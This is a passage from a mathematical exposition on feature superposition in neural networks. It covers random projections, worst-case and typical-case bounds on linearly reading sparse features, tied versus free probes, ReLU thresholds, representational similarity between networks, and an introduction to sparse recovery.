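A linear map from m dimensions to d sends a subspace of at least m − d dimensions to zero. With a million features and 11,842 dimensions, that subspace has at least 988,158 dimensions. The lemma therefore can't rule out nonzero inputs that produce a zero activation vector. It only shows that a random matrix is unlikely to send any of the listed differences to zero. The list must also be independent of the matrix, because anyone who sees the matrix first can choose a nonzero input that the matrix sends to zero. To cover every k-sparse input at once, we need the restricted isometry property.

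Even a simple linear readout has a guaranteed error bound for listed inputs. Suppose we list a million features, a million inputs scaled to length 1, and the negatives of both. With ε = 0.1, 13,031 dimensions are enough to keep every readout within 0.1√k of the correct value when a listed input has k features active at value 1. The error stays below 1/2 for up to 24 active features, so a cutoff at 1/2 separates active features from inactive ones.

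This guarantee covers only inputs on the list, and it doesn't provide exact values. Because f preserves distances, we could identify a listed input by comparing h with the image of every point on the list, but this method cannot compute an unknown x. Gupta's and Phillips's notes both treat recovering sparse vectors as a separate problem that needs its own algorithm.

Trained feature directions are not random either. *Representational Capacity* (2026) applies a form of the bound to the token embeddings of Llama 2 7B, the vectors that represent its 32,000 vocabulary items in 4,096 dimensions. With an overlap of 0.0645 and a constant tightened by simulations of random vectors, the formula allows only 277 directions, far fewer than the 32,000 embeddings. The paper attributes the gap to training, which it argues produces far more nearly orthogonal directions than chance would.

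The discrepancy is weaker evidence than it appears. The lemma guarantees that at least 277 directions fit, so fitting more is consistent with it. To show that training beats chance, 0.0645 would have to be the largest overlap among all 512 million pairs of tokens. The sign-vector formula already gives 32,000 directions with overlaps below about 0.10, and a typical random pair overlaps by only 0.016. Training can also systematically increase overlaps, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that tend to occur together.

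### Comparing two networks that compress the same features

Random projections also help explain why two networks with the same features can look different. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study networks a and b that receive the same feature values x but store them with different dictionaries A_a and A_b. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare such systems using representational similarity analysis. For each network, they compute the inner product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, then correlate the two sets of results.

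Suppose that feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Liu and colleagues show that for a large number of inputs the similarity score approaches

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

where G = AᵀA is a network's table of overlaps between feature directions and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Linear centered kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit. Both scores depend on how the networks arrange the features, even though the features themselves are identical. For two independent random dictionaries of width d, the score is about d/(d + m).

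These low scores are consistent with the lemma. Both dictionaries nearly preserve the inner products between inputs, but the true inner products hardly vary. For vectors scaled to length 1, their variance across random pairs of inputs is about 1/m, while each projection adds an independent error with variance of about 1/d. The shared fraction of the variance is therefore (1/m)/(1/m + 1/d), which is d/(d + m). When m is much larger than d, even a small projection error is much larger than the differences between the true inner products. If the inputs came in groups with many features in common, their inner products would vary more and the score would be higher. The low scores therefore result as much from the assumption of uncorrelated features as from compression.

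Liu and colleagues tested the formula with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, each of which kept its k largest feature values, with k between 2 and 64. They averaged the scores over 200 pairs of random Gaussian dictionaries. They varied d from 0.2 to 5 times k ln(m/k), which they used as a rough marker for where recovery becomes possible because the exact constant is unknown. The scores rose steadily with d and closely followed the formula, even though the simulated values were never negative and so did not have mean zero.

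The formula doesn't contain k, so you can't tell from the score whether the features are recoverable. At the marker, the score is about 0.01 for k = 2 (d ≈ 12) and 0.15 for k = 64 (d ≈ 176). At five times the marker, the scores are only 0.06 and 0.47.

This simulation had no decoder, but Liu and colleagues then trained dictionaries together with decoders on 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active. Above the marker, linear regression on the features decoded from one network predicted the other network's activation vectors almost perfectly, and better than regression on the raw activations did. Sparse autoencoders, which had to learn the features from activations alone, came close to the same result. Below the marker, the predictions got worse.

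Compression can reverse a ranking. In a third simulation, each network had 1,000 features, and pairs of networks shared between 70% and 100% of them. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than more heavily compressed pairs with identical features. For example, with 50 active features per network, the formula for random dictionaries gives 0.22 for two networks of width 449 that share 70% of their features. If they share all their features but one network has width 150, the score is 0.20.

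The evidence for trained networks is less direct. Liu and colleagues compared layers of the image models DINO and CLIP. In most of the 1,260 comparisons, a sparse autoencoder's features predicted the other model's activations better than raw activations did, as we would expect under superposition. However, they trained each pair of autoencoders partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, and gave each autoencoder twice as many units as the original layer had neurons. Both choices could improve the predictions even without superposition.

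## Reading features with one fixed linear map

A neuron in the next layer first takes the inner product of the activation vector h with a fixed list of weights. If that operation is enough to read a feature, the next layer can use the feature immediately. Linear probes, which are simple models that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activations, use the same operation.

Let b_i be the vector of weights that reads feature i, called its probe vector. Since h = Ax,

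b_i · h = (b_i · a_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (b_i · a_j) x_j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Shi and colleagues add a third term, b_i · z, for any noise or unmodelled structure z in the activation vector. A readout is tied if every probe equals its feature's direction (b_i = a_i), and free if the probes can be any vectors. In both cases the probes do not depend on which features are active.

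### How interference adds up

In a tied readout with unit-length directions and feature values between −1 and 1, each other active feature j shifts the readout of feature i by at most |a_i · a_j|, which is at most the coherence μ. With k active features, the error is therefore at most kμ, or (k − 1)μ if feature i is active. The error reaches this bound only if every overlap equals μ and every contribution has the same sign.

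With random directions, the contributions have random signs and partly cancel. Each overlap has variance 1/d and the contributions are independent, so their variances add up to Σx_j²/d, which is at most k/d. The typical error is therefore about √(k/d).

The worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.11. With 16 active features, the worst-case bound is 1.8, nearly twice the largest value a feature can take, while the typical error is 1/16, or about 0.06.

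A better arrangement can lower the worst case but hardly affects the typical one. Suppose the support is uniformly random and the active values are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean squared interference on an inactive feature, averaged over features, is then k times the average squared overlap. By the argument behind the Welch bound, that average can't be much below 1/d when m is much larger than d. So with a tied readout, no arrangement can bring the typical error much below √(k/d).

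### Representation and accessibility

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues treat this as two separate claims:

- Linear representation means that h = Ax.
- Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector b_i with |b_i · h − x_i| < ε for every input in some specified set.

Representation is about how the network writes features, and accessibility is about how later layers can read them. Steering a model by adding a_i to its activations relies on representation, while training linear probes relies on accessibility. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) follows Hänni and colleagues (2024) in calling features "ε-linearly represented" if a linear readout recovers them to within ε, which is what Garg and colleagues call accessibility.

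An example from Shi and colleagues has the first property but not the second. Two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the representation is h = x₁ − x₂, which is exactly linear. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, each contributes half the variance of h, and no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however small p is. A nonlinear readout can do much better when features are rare, because the sign of h then nearly always shows which one is active.

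### An upper bound for all sparse inputs

In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues study how many dimensions linear accessibility requires. They look for the smallest d at which some dictionary and some set of probes keep every readout within ε of its true value, for every k-sparse x with entries in [−1, 1]. This is a worst-case guarantee, since the same dictionary and probes must work for every possible support.

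Their upper bound uses a tied readout and directions with coherence below ε/k, which keeps the interference below ε. Random sign vectors meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For a fixed ε, d therefore needs to grow only as k² log m. If k is also fixed, the number of accessible features can grow exponentially with d. The next layer can't read all of them at once, however, because a layer of d₂ neurons supplies only d₂ linear probes, as Garg and colleagues note. A feature is accessible if the next layer could read it, whether or not it does.

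The square on k is unavoidable in any proof that relies on kμ < ε when m is at least 2d, because the Welch bound then keeps the coherence μ above about 0.7/√d, which forces d to be of order k²/ε² or more. As Shi and colleagues point out, this limits only what can be proved from coherence. The bound kμ may be pessimistic, and free probes might avoid interference that tied ones pick up.

### The lower bound

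Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of dictionary and probes avoids the nearly quadratic cost. For k ≥ 2, every linear readout that meets the worst-case guarantee needs

d ≥ c · (k²/log k) · log(m/k)

where c depends only on ε. The theorem requires ε to exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 0.07 for a million features with ten active.

The proof uses the m × m matrix C = BᵀA, where the columns of B are the probes. The entry C_ij = b_i · a_j is the response of probe i to feature j. A response is called strong if i ≠ j and |C_ij| > ε/k. The proof assumes that d is too small and derives a contradiction by counting the strong responses in two ways.

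Each probe responds strongly to fewer than 2k other features. Suppose instead that probe i responded strongly to at least 2k of them. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of those responses would have the same sign. If we set k such features to 1 and all others to 0, the readout of feature i would be off by more than k · ε/k = ε, contradicting the guarantee.

**A strong response in every large group.** An input with only feature i active, at value 1, shows that C_ii must lie within ε of 1. Now pick any r = m/(4k + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns of C. This smaller matrix has rank at most d, because C does. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes the diagonal 1 without changing the rank. If the group contained no strong response, every other entry would be at most ε/((1 − ε)k), and Alon's rank bound would give

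d ≥ c′ · ((1 − ε)k/ε)² · ln r / ln((1 − ε)k/ε)

for some constant c′. If d is smaller than that, every group of r features contains a strong response.

**Some probe has too many strong responses.** The proof uses a graph with one point per feature and a link between two features if the probe of either responds strongly to the other. Every group of r points contains a link. Turán's theorem limits the number of links in a graph with no r points all linked to one another. The unlinked pairs form such a graph, so the original graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 links. Each link stands for at least one strong response, so by the pigeonhole principle some probe has at least m/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k strong responses. That contradicts the first step, so d can't be smaller than Alon's bound allows.

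With a million features and k = 10, each group has about 24,400 features. If every such group contained a link, there would be at least 20 million links, or 20 per probe on average. At least one probe would then respond strongly to 20 other features, and ten of those responses would have the same sign.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k, apart from constants that depend on ε. The lower bound's constant is unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate a minimum width for a particular model. The bound does show that linear readouts need d to grow faster than the optimisation methods of compressed sensing do, since those need d to grow only as k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues also show that the lower bound still holds when a bias and an increasing activation function are added.

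### Probes that point away from their features

The proof has to consider free probes because a good readout doesn't require nearly orthogonal feature directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". For a similar numerical example, let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45° apart. Interference depends on b_i · a_j rather than a_i · a_j, so the probes b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (0, √2) read both features exactly, since each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

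With more features than dimensions, the directions can be even closer together. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_m and two further vectors a* and b*, and set

a_i = c_i + λa*, b_i = c_i + λb*

In the simplest version, a* and b* each have their own dimension, perpendicular to each other and to every c_i. Then b_i · a_j = c_i · c_j, so the readout has the same signal and interference as a tied readout of the c's. For λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, but the cosine between a feature's direction and its own probe is only 0.1, an angle of 84°.

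The trick works because every active feature adds to a shared component along a*, which doesn't affect any probe's output. Every probe has a large component along b*, where the activation vector is always zero. This version needs two extra dimensions. Garg and colleagues instead draw a* and b* from the same nearly orthogonal set as the c's, which can multiply the interference by (1 + λ)², or 16 here. They can still meet any tolerance by making that set more nearly orthogonal, and the required dimension still grows as k² log m.

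The example shows that large cosines between feature directions in a trained network don't prove that the features interfere. Sparse autoencoders use separate sets of weights to read and write features, and Garg and colleagues report some confusion about which set holds the "true" directions. Their construction shows that a feature can have two legitimate directions, one for writing and one for reading.

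Limits on the lengths of the vectors restrict how far apart these directions can be. A probe's response to its own feature is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and it must be at least 1 − ε. If neither length exceeds γ, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the construction with λ = 3, both lengths are √10, so the cosine can be as low as 0.1.

If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least 1 − ε. The cosine between two different feature directions is then at most ε + √(1 − (1 − ε)²). This limit is loose for ε = 0.1, at 0.54, but falls to 0.15 for ε = 0.01. As ε approaches zero, each probe must approach its feature's direction, and different feature directions must become orthogonal.

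In practice, shorter probes pick up less noise. The noise term b_i · z grows in proportion to the probe's length, so independent noise of equal size in every dimension would affect these probes √10 times as much as unit-length ones.

### A guarantee for one support

The worst-case guarantee covers an enormous number of inputs. A million features have about 3 × 10⁵³ possible supports of size ten, most of which no text would ever produce. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore asks for less. He fixes one support of at most k features, then draws the dictionary at random, with each direction independent and uniform on the unit sphere. The active values can follow any distribution on [−1, 1] that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Without noise, a tied readout recovers all m values to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ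 if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

This grows linearly with k. To see why, fix the direction a_i and consider its overlap U with another random direction. U is symmetric around zero, and its even moments (the averages of U², U⁴ and so on) are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d. It follows that the mean of exp(sU) is at most exp(s²/(2d)) for any number s. Given a_i, the contributions of different active features are independent, so for their sum I the mean of exp(sI) is at most exp(s²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality with s = dε/k, applied to both tails, gives

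P(|I| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

Summing this probability over the m features gives the bound. The ratio k/d in the exponent is the variance of the interference. The worst-case bound instead comes from comparing ε with kμ, which introduces k².

Vompa handles noise by reserving a share α of the tolerance for it, which replaces ε with (1 − α)ε in the formula. Reserving half the tolerance therefore quadruples the required dimension. He notes that this split is cautious, because either noise or interference can exceed its share when the other is small.

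Vompa's simulations compare the failure rate with a sharper estimate that treats interference as normally distributed. They cover 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features, 64 to 512 dimensions, and nine error tolerances, with 40,000 trials for each combination. Every active feature has the value 1. To limit sampling noise, he compares the rates only in settings with at least 100 failures, a failure rate of at least 0.25%. As failures become rarer, the estimate and the simulated rate converge. With two active features, the estimate is too high because a single large overlap spoils both readouts and the estimate counts it twice.

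Vompa also tries dictionaries with other coordinate distributions and gets similar results. The simulations therefore support the formula for random dictionaries, but not the assumption that a trained network's dictionary is random. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

### Four active features or twenty-six

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a million features with random directions. We want every readout to be within 0.5 of the correct value, and we accept a 1% chance that the random draw fails.

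For the worst-case guarantee, Garg and colleagues' formula gives

μ = √(2(2 ln 10⁶ + ln 100)/4,096) = 0.1255

and 0.5/0.1255 = 3.98, or about four active features. Strictly, the calculation certifies only three, because four give a bound of 0.502. Accepting a 1.3% chance of failure instead of 1% would be enough to certify four.

For a single support, Vompa's formula gives

k ≤ 4,096 × 0.5² / (2 ln(2 × 10⁶/0.01)) = 1,024/38.23 = 26.8

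so it certifies 26 active features. The typical interference is then √(26/4,096) = 0.08, about a sixth of the tolerance. The wide margin is necessary because a million readouts must all be correct at once. The normal approximation would allow 31.

The table shows how many dimensions the two formulas require for other values of k, with the same number of features, tolerance and chance of failure.

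| Active features (k) | Every support at once | One support fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,127 | 612 |
| 10 | 25,789 | 1,530 |
| 26 | 174,334 | 3,976 |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 15,292 |

In the last row, the worst-case formula requires more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would use fewer.

Carefully arranged directions improve the worst-case figure. The polynomial construction with r = 3 fits 16.7 million directions into 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most 2/63, which certifies 15 active features. The Welch bound implies that coherence cannot certify more than 32 active features for any set of a million directions at this width.

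### Why the two bounds are compatible

Vompa's probability is over the dictionary. For each support, 99% of dictionaries work, but the ones that fail can differ between supports. Someone who sees the drawn dictionary can therefore look for a support on which it fails. Garg and colleagues require a single dictionary that works for all supports.

Such a support is easy to find. For a typical feature among the million, the absolute values of its eight largest overlaps with other features add up to about 0.58. If those eight features are active at +1 or −1, with signs chosen so that their contributions add, the original feature will read about 0.58 even though it is inactive. A random set of 26 features contains those eight with a probability below 10⁻³⁷. The dictionary can therefore fail on eight chosen features even though it succeeds on nearly every random set of 26.

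We can also extend Vompa's argument to cover every support. Interference is linear in the feature values, so for a given support it is largest when every active value is +1 or −1. There are C(m, k) supports of size k, each with 2^k sign patterns. We apply the argument to each combination of support and signs and add up the probabilities of failure, which adds ln(2^k C(m, k)) to the logarithm in his formula. The extra term is about k ln(2em/k), so the required dimension again grows with k². In the example, this guarantees a correct reading for every support of five active features, slightly more than the coherence calculation guarantees.

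For a trained network, we want to know how well a fixed dictionary works on the inputs the network receives. If those inputs are independent of the dictionary, Vompa's bound implies that the readout fails on at most 1% of them, averaged over random dictionaries. At least 90% of dictionaries therefore fail on no more than 10% of inputs.

Training breaks this independence because it sets the network's feature directions based on the data. If related features overlap, as Prieto and colleagues found, the features that interfere most may also be the ones that occur together most often. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is usually helpful, but Vompa points out that a network may also need to handle "Christmas in July", where the overlap doesn't help.

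### Average error with tied and free readouts

Both bounds limit the largest error on any feature. If we measure the mean squared error instead, free probes appear to have a large advantage. Shi and colleagues work this out under the following assumptions:

- The feature values have mean zero and equal variance σ², and are uncorrelated.
- There is no noise in the activation vector.
- The feature directions have length 1 and form a tight frame, so that AAᵀ = (m/d)I.

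For a tied readout, the total squared error is σ² times the sum of all squared overlaps, which in a tight frame takes its minimum value, m(m − d)/d. For a free readout, the matrix BᵀA has rank at most d, and the closest such matrix to the m × m identity leaves a squared error of m − d. The two totals are therefore

tied: σ² · m(m − d)/d; free: σ² · (m − d)

The tied error is m/d times larger, which is 244 times in the example with a million features.

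In a tight frame, the best free probe is b_i = (d/m)a_i, which points in the same direction as the tied probe but is shorter. Shortening the probe lowers the mean squared error, but it doesn't make active features easier to distinguish from interference, because both shrink by the same factor. For the three directions at 120°, the best probes are two-thirds as long as the feature directions, and the total error falls from 1.5σ² to σ². In the example, they are 0.004 times as long, so an active feature with value 1 contributes only 0.004 to its own readout. This readout has the smallest mean squared error but misses the tolerance of 0.5 for nearly every active feature.

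Free probes help more when they can change direction. For example, the pair of directions at 45° is not a tight frame, and its tied readout has a total error of σ², which the free probes given earlier reduce to zero. Free probes can also exploit correlations between features. If the feature values vary only within a subspace of at most d dimensions, and A maps different points in that subspace to different activation vectors, free probes can recover every value exactly, even when there are more features than dimensions.

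Mean squared error also makes the tied readout look worse than the earlier example suggested. Suppose each input activates 26 of the million features at random, each with a value of +1 or −1 chosen at random. In a tight frame, each readout has a typical error of about 0.08, small compared with an active value of 1. But the squared errors add up to about 6,300 per input, while the squared feature values add up to only 26. Nearly all of that error comes from the 999,974 inactive features, whose readouts are slightly above or below zero.

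## What a bias and a threshold add to the linear readout

After taking an inner product, a neuron adds a bias, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the input, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The smallest case where the bias and nonlinearity matter is two features sharing one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each then has variance p(1 − p), h has variance 2p(1 − p), and the covariance of x₁ with h is p(1 − p). The best linear readout, even with a constant added, explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation:

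R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

Since p cancels, making the features rarer doesn't help. Now read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readouts are correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case h = 0 and each readout is off by 1, so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Above p = 1/3, the linear readout does better.

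Shi and colleagues compare this arrangement with one that gives the whole dimension to the first feature and always guesses 0 for the second. The total squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so sharing has the lower error when p is below 1/2. Guessing the second feature's average value is a fairer alternative, with an error of p(1 − p), and it lowers the crossover to 1/3.

No bias was needed here because all the interference was negative. In the toy network's pentagon, an active feature also adds 0.31 to the readouts of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes this positive interference, but it reduces the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69.

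### Separating active features from inactive ones

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout ReLU(AᵀAx + b), which has the same form as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. They require only that it identify the support, meaning that output i is positive if and only if feature i is active. They restrict feature values to 0 and 1, because a very small positive value would be lost in the interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* points out that when m > d, a linear readout can't reproduce the values exactly, but a cutoff can still identify the support exactly.

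Output i is positive when the linear readout exceeds −b_i, so −b_i acts as the cutoff. It should lie somewhere between the readouts of inactive features, near 0, and those of active ones, near 1. The bias is therefore negative. For unit-length directions and features that are independently active with probability p, Ivanitskiy and colleagues choose

b_i = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} a_i · a_j

The first term puts the cutoff halfway between 0 and 1, and the second subtracts the average interference. If the feature directions add up to zero, the sum is −1 and every bias equals −1/2 + p. With this choice,

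a_i · h + b_i = (x_i − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j)(x_j − p)

The readout identifies the whole support if the last sum stays below 1/2 in absolute value for every feature.

### Random supports

Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its mean, given the total variance and the largest possible term. Each term above has mean zero, size at most μ and variance at most p(a_i · a_j)². In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of a_i with all m directions, including itself, add up to m/d. The total variance is therefore at most pm/d = k/d, where k = pm is now the expected number of active features. Applying the inequality to each feature and adding up the failure probabilities gives

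P(some feature is misread) ≤ 2m exp(−(1/8) / (k/d + μ/6))

This is at most δ if

k ≤ d · [1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6]

If μ is small compared with 1/ln m, k can therefore be of order d/log m. At μ = 0, the formula is the same as Vompa's with a tolerance of 1/2. But here the dictionary is fixed and the support is random, the reverse of Vompa's setup. This is closer to a trained network, which has one dictionary and many inputs, although real features are not active independently of one another.

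The condition on μ is hard to meet. With a million features and δ = 0.01, the bracket is positive only if μ is below 0.039, but a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11. The theorem gives no guarantee for that many random directions until the width reaches roughly 33,000.

For random directions there is a much sharper result. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give every entry of A an independent normal distribution and choose the k active features uniformly at random. The interference in each readout is then roughly normal with standard deviation σ = √(k/d). Among the m − k inactive features, the highest readout is about σ√(2 ln(m − k)). Among the k active ones, the lowest is about 1 − σ√(2 ln k). A common cutoff fits between the two if

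d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp as k and m/k grow. With a few percent more dimensions, the probability of reading every feature correctly approaches 1, and with a few percent fewer it approaches 0, whatever common cutoff is used.

The best cutoff lies above 1/2, because there are far more inactive features than active ones and their extreme readouts stray further. Keeping the cutoff at 1/2 requires 8k ln(m − k) dimensions, up to four times as many as the best cutoff needs. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas allow about 37 active features with a cutoff of 1/2 and about 62 with a cutoff near 0.65. These figures are rough because the theorem describes a limit.

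### A test that covers every support

For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues find an exact condition that a computer can check. When feature i is inactive, its readout is highest if the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active. Call the sum of those overlaps P_k(i). When feature i is active, its readout is lowest if the other k − 1 active features are the ones with the most negative overlaps. Call the sum of their absolute values N_{k−1}(i). The cutoff must be at least P_k(i) and less than 1 − N_{k−1}(i), so a suitable one exists exactly when

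P_k(i) + N_{k−1}(i) < 1

If this condition holds for every feature, the readout identifies every support of up to k features. Checking it only requires sorting each row of AᵀA. By contrast, the corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the null space property, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

For Gaussian matrices, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that, with 90% probability, the largest such k is at least of order √(d/log m) and at most of order √d. The constants leave a wide range, from 2 to 215 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

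In an equiangular tight frame every overlap has absolute value μ, so the condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1, provided that some feature has enough overlaps of each sign to produce the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that such a feature always exists when m > d + 1. The exact limit on k is then 1/μ rounded up to an integer, halved, and rounded down. When m is much larger than d, this is about √d/2.

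### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

Their illustration is an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, for which the Welch bound gives

μ = √((50 − 25)/(25 × 49)) = 1/7

The directions sum to zero, so each feature's overlaps with the other 49 sum to −1, which means 21 of them are +1/7 and 28 are −1/7. The table shows the most extreme readouts possible for several numbers of active features.

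| Active features | Highest readout of an inactive feature | Lowest readout of an active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 2/7 |

A cutoff of 1/2 therefore works for every set of three active features. With four, a feature's readout can be 4/7 whether the feature is active or inactive, so no cutoff for that feature works on every input.

Even so, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six features that a cutoff of 6/7 identifies correctly. When six features are active, no inactive feature's readout can exceed 6/7, so the cutoff never produces a false detection, though it could miss an active feature. Each active feature overlaps with the other five, and its readout exceeds 6/7 if at least three of those overlaps are positive. This holds for all six features in the example.

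The example shows that recovery can succeed beyond the guaranteed limit, but most sets of six don't pass at this cutoff. If the signs were independent, with 21 in 49 positive, only about 2% of sets would. A lower cutoff would miss fewer active features but would sometimes report inactive ones as active.

### How far apart the worst and typical cases are

As with the linear readout, interference grows in proportion to the number of active features, k, in the worst case, but only in proportion to √k for a typical set of active features. If overlaps are about 1/√d, interference stays below 1/2 for up to roughly √d/2 active features in the worst case and d/(8 ln m) in the typical case.

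The second expression grows faster with d, but it isn't necessarily larger at the width of a real model. For example, the 262,144 polynomial directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps of −1/63, 0 or 1/63. The worst-case condition is then (2k − 1)/63 < 1, so the readout identifies every support of up to 31 features. With δ = 0.01, the Bernstein formula certifies only 17 active features on average, even though it allows some supports to fail. This lower number reflects a loose bound, since typical supports can't be harder than the worst ones. The order d/log m therefore describes growth and doesn't by itself show that random supports allow more active features at a particular width.

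### Why the near-quadratic cost remains

The results so far use tied readouts. Garg and colleagues show that a worst-case lower bound on the number of dimensions also applies to free probes with a bias and an activation function. Suppose each feature i has a probe b_i and a cutoff t_i, and b_i · h exceeds t_i exactly when feature i is active, for every k-sparse input with values 0 and 1. Then the number of dimensions must again be at least a constant times (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

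The proof adapts the one for linear readouts. The readout is 0 when no features are active, so t_i can't be negative. It must exceed t_i when only feature i is active, so we can rescale each probe to make b_i · a_i = 1, and t_i is then below 1. If d were too small, the same counting argument would give a probe that responds to 2k other features with absolute value above 1/k. At least k of those responses would have the same sign. If they are positive, activating those k features gives a readout above 1 although feature i is inactive, which is a contradiction.

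Garg and colleagues write out only this positive case. For k ≥ 4, we can cover the negative case by counting responses above 1/(k − 1) instead, which changes only the constant. When feature i is active together with k − 1 features that have negative responses, its readout is then below 0, and so wrongly below the cutoff. They also state their theorem for all k below √m, but the proof applies Alon's rank bound to groups of m/(4k + 1) features, which requires k²(4k + 1) < m. For a million features, the proof therefore covers at most 62 active ones.

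An increasing activation function doesn't help detect whether feature i is active, because it preserves the order of the linear readout's values. If the output is positive exactly when the feature is active, the linear readout must be higher on every input where the feature is active than on any input where it isn't. Some cutoff on the linear readout would therefore detect the feature equally well.

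This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where a ReLU made such a difference. That arrangement identifies every support only for k = 1, and the bound is trivial in that case. Two dimensions are enough for any number of binary features if at most one is active at a time. If the m feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, each feature's readout is 1 when that feature is active and at most cos(2π/m) when another is. A threshold between these two values always works in principle, but for a million features the gap is only 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so even slight noise would cause errors.

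The one-dimensional example fails at k = 2, because two active features produce the same h as none. Its R² is high only because two features are rarely active together. If we store a million features as opposite pairs in 500,000 dimensions, with ten active on average, only about one input in 20,000 activates both members of a pair. The readout is almost always correct, but it doesn't meet the worst-case guarantee even for two active features.

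### Features of different sizes

Identifying the support is easier than recovering values, even when every value is 0 or 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a condition for every output, after doubling, to be within ε of the true value:

k ≤ d · [ε²/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − εμ/6]

When μ is negligible, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 100 times as many dimensions as identifying the support.

If active values range from α to 1, the smallest one limits the cutoff. An active feature with value α can have a readout as low as α − N_{k−1}(i), while an inactive one can have a readout as high as P_k(i), so the worst-case condition becomes P_k(i) + N_{k−1}(i) < α. In the frame with 50 features, the guarantee falls from three active features to two at α = 1/2. At α = 1/7 or below, there is no guarantee, because a single active feature of value 1 can give an inactive one a readout of 1/7. In *Near-Floor Geometry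 Is Generic*, the number of active features at which a feature stays separable also depends on the smallest value to be detected.

Weak features lower the permitted number of active features even more under a typical-case guarantee, where that number scales with α². With a cutoff of α/2, Vompa's formula allows 26 active features at α = 1 in the example with a million features and 4,096 dimensions, but only six at α = 1/2. Both counts allow the other active features to have values up to 1. If all values are small, the interference is small too, so the limit depends on how weak a feature is relative to the others active at the same time.

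A ReLU also distorts the values it lets through, because it subtracts the same cutoff c from each of them. Doubling the output after a cutoff of 1/2 restores a value of 1 but turns 0.75 into 0.5. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a cutoff of 0.1 sets a tenth of the active values to zero even without interference. The mean squared error is 2.8% of the mean squared value, or 0.8% if we rescale the output optimally. A cutoff of 0.5 sets half of the active values to zero, and the error is 50% without rescaling and 22% with it.

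## Recovering sparse features by optimization

A readout with fixed weights computes each feature's value separately, so any interference from the other features remains in the estimate. Sparse recovery estimates all the values together by searching for a sparse x that satisfies h = Ax, so it can account for one feature's contribution while estimating another.

A small example has four feature directions in three dimensions, the coordinate axes and the diagonal between them:

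a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3

Suppose the true values are x = (1, 0, 0, 2). The activation vector is then h = (2.15, 1.15, 1.15), and the tied linear readout returns about 2.15, 1.15, 1.15 and 2.58, so all four features appear active. A cutoff between 1.15 and 2.15 would correctly select features 1 and 4 here, but it would miss feature 1 if it were active alone with value 1.

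### Many solutions, one of them sparse

The equation h = Ax stands for three equations in four unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Since a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = √3 a₄, adding any multiple t of the vector (1, 1, 1, −√3) to x leaves h unchanged. The solutions are

(1 + t, t, t, 2 − √3 t)

Two features are active at t = 0, three at t = −1 and t = 2/√3, and four at every other t. The true x is therefore the only solution with fewer than three active features.

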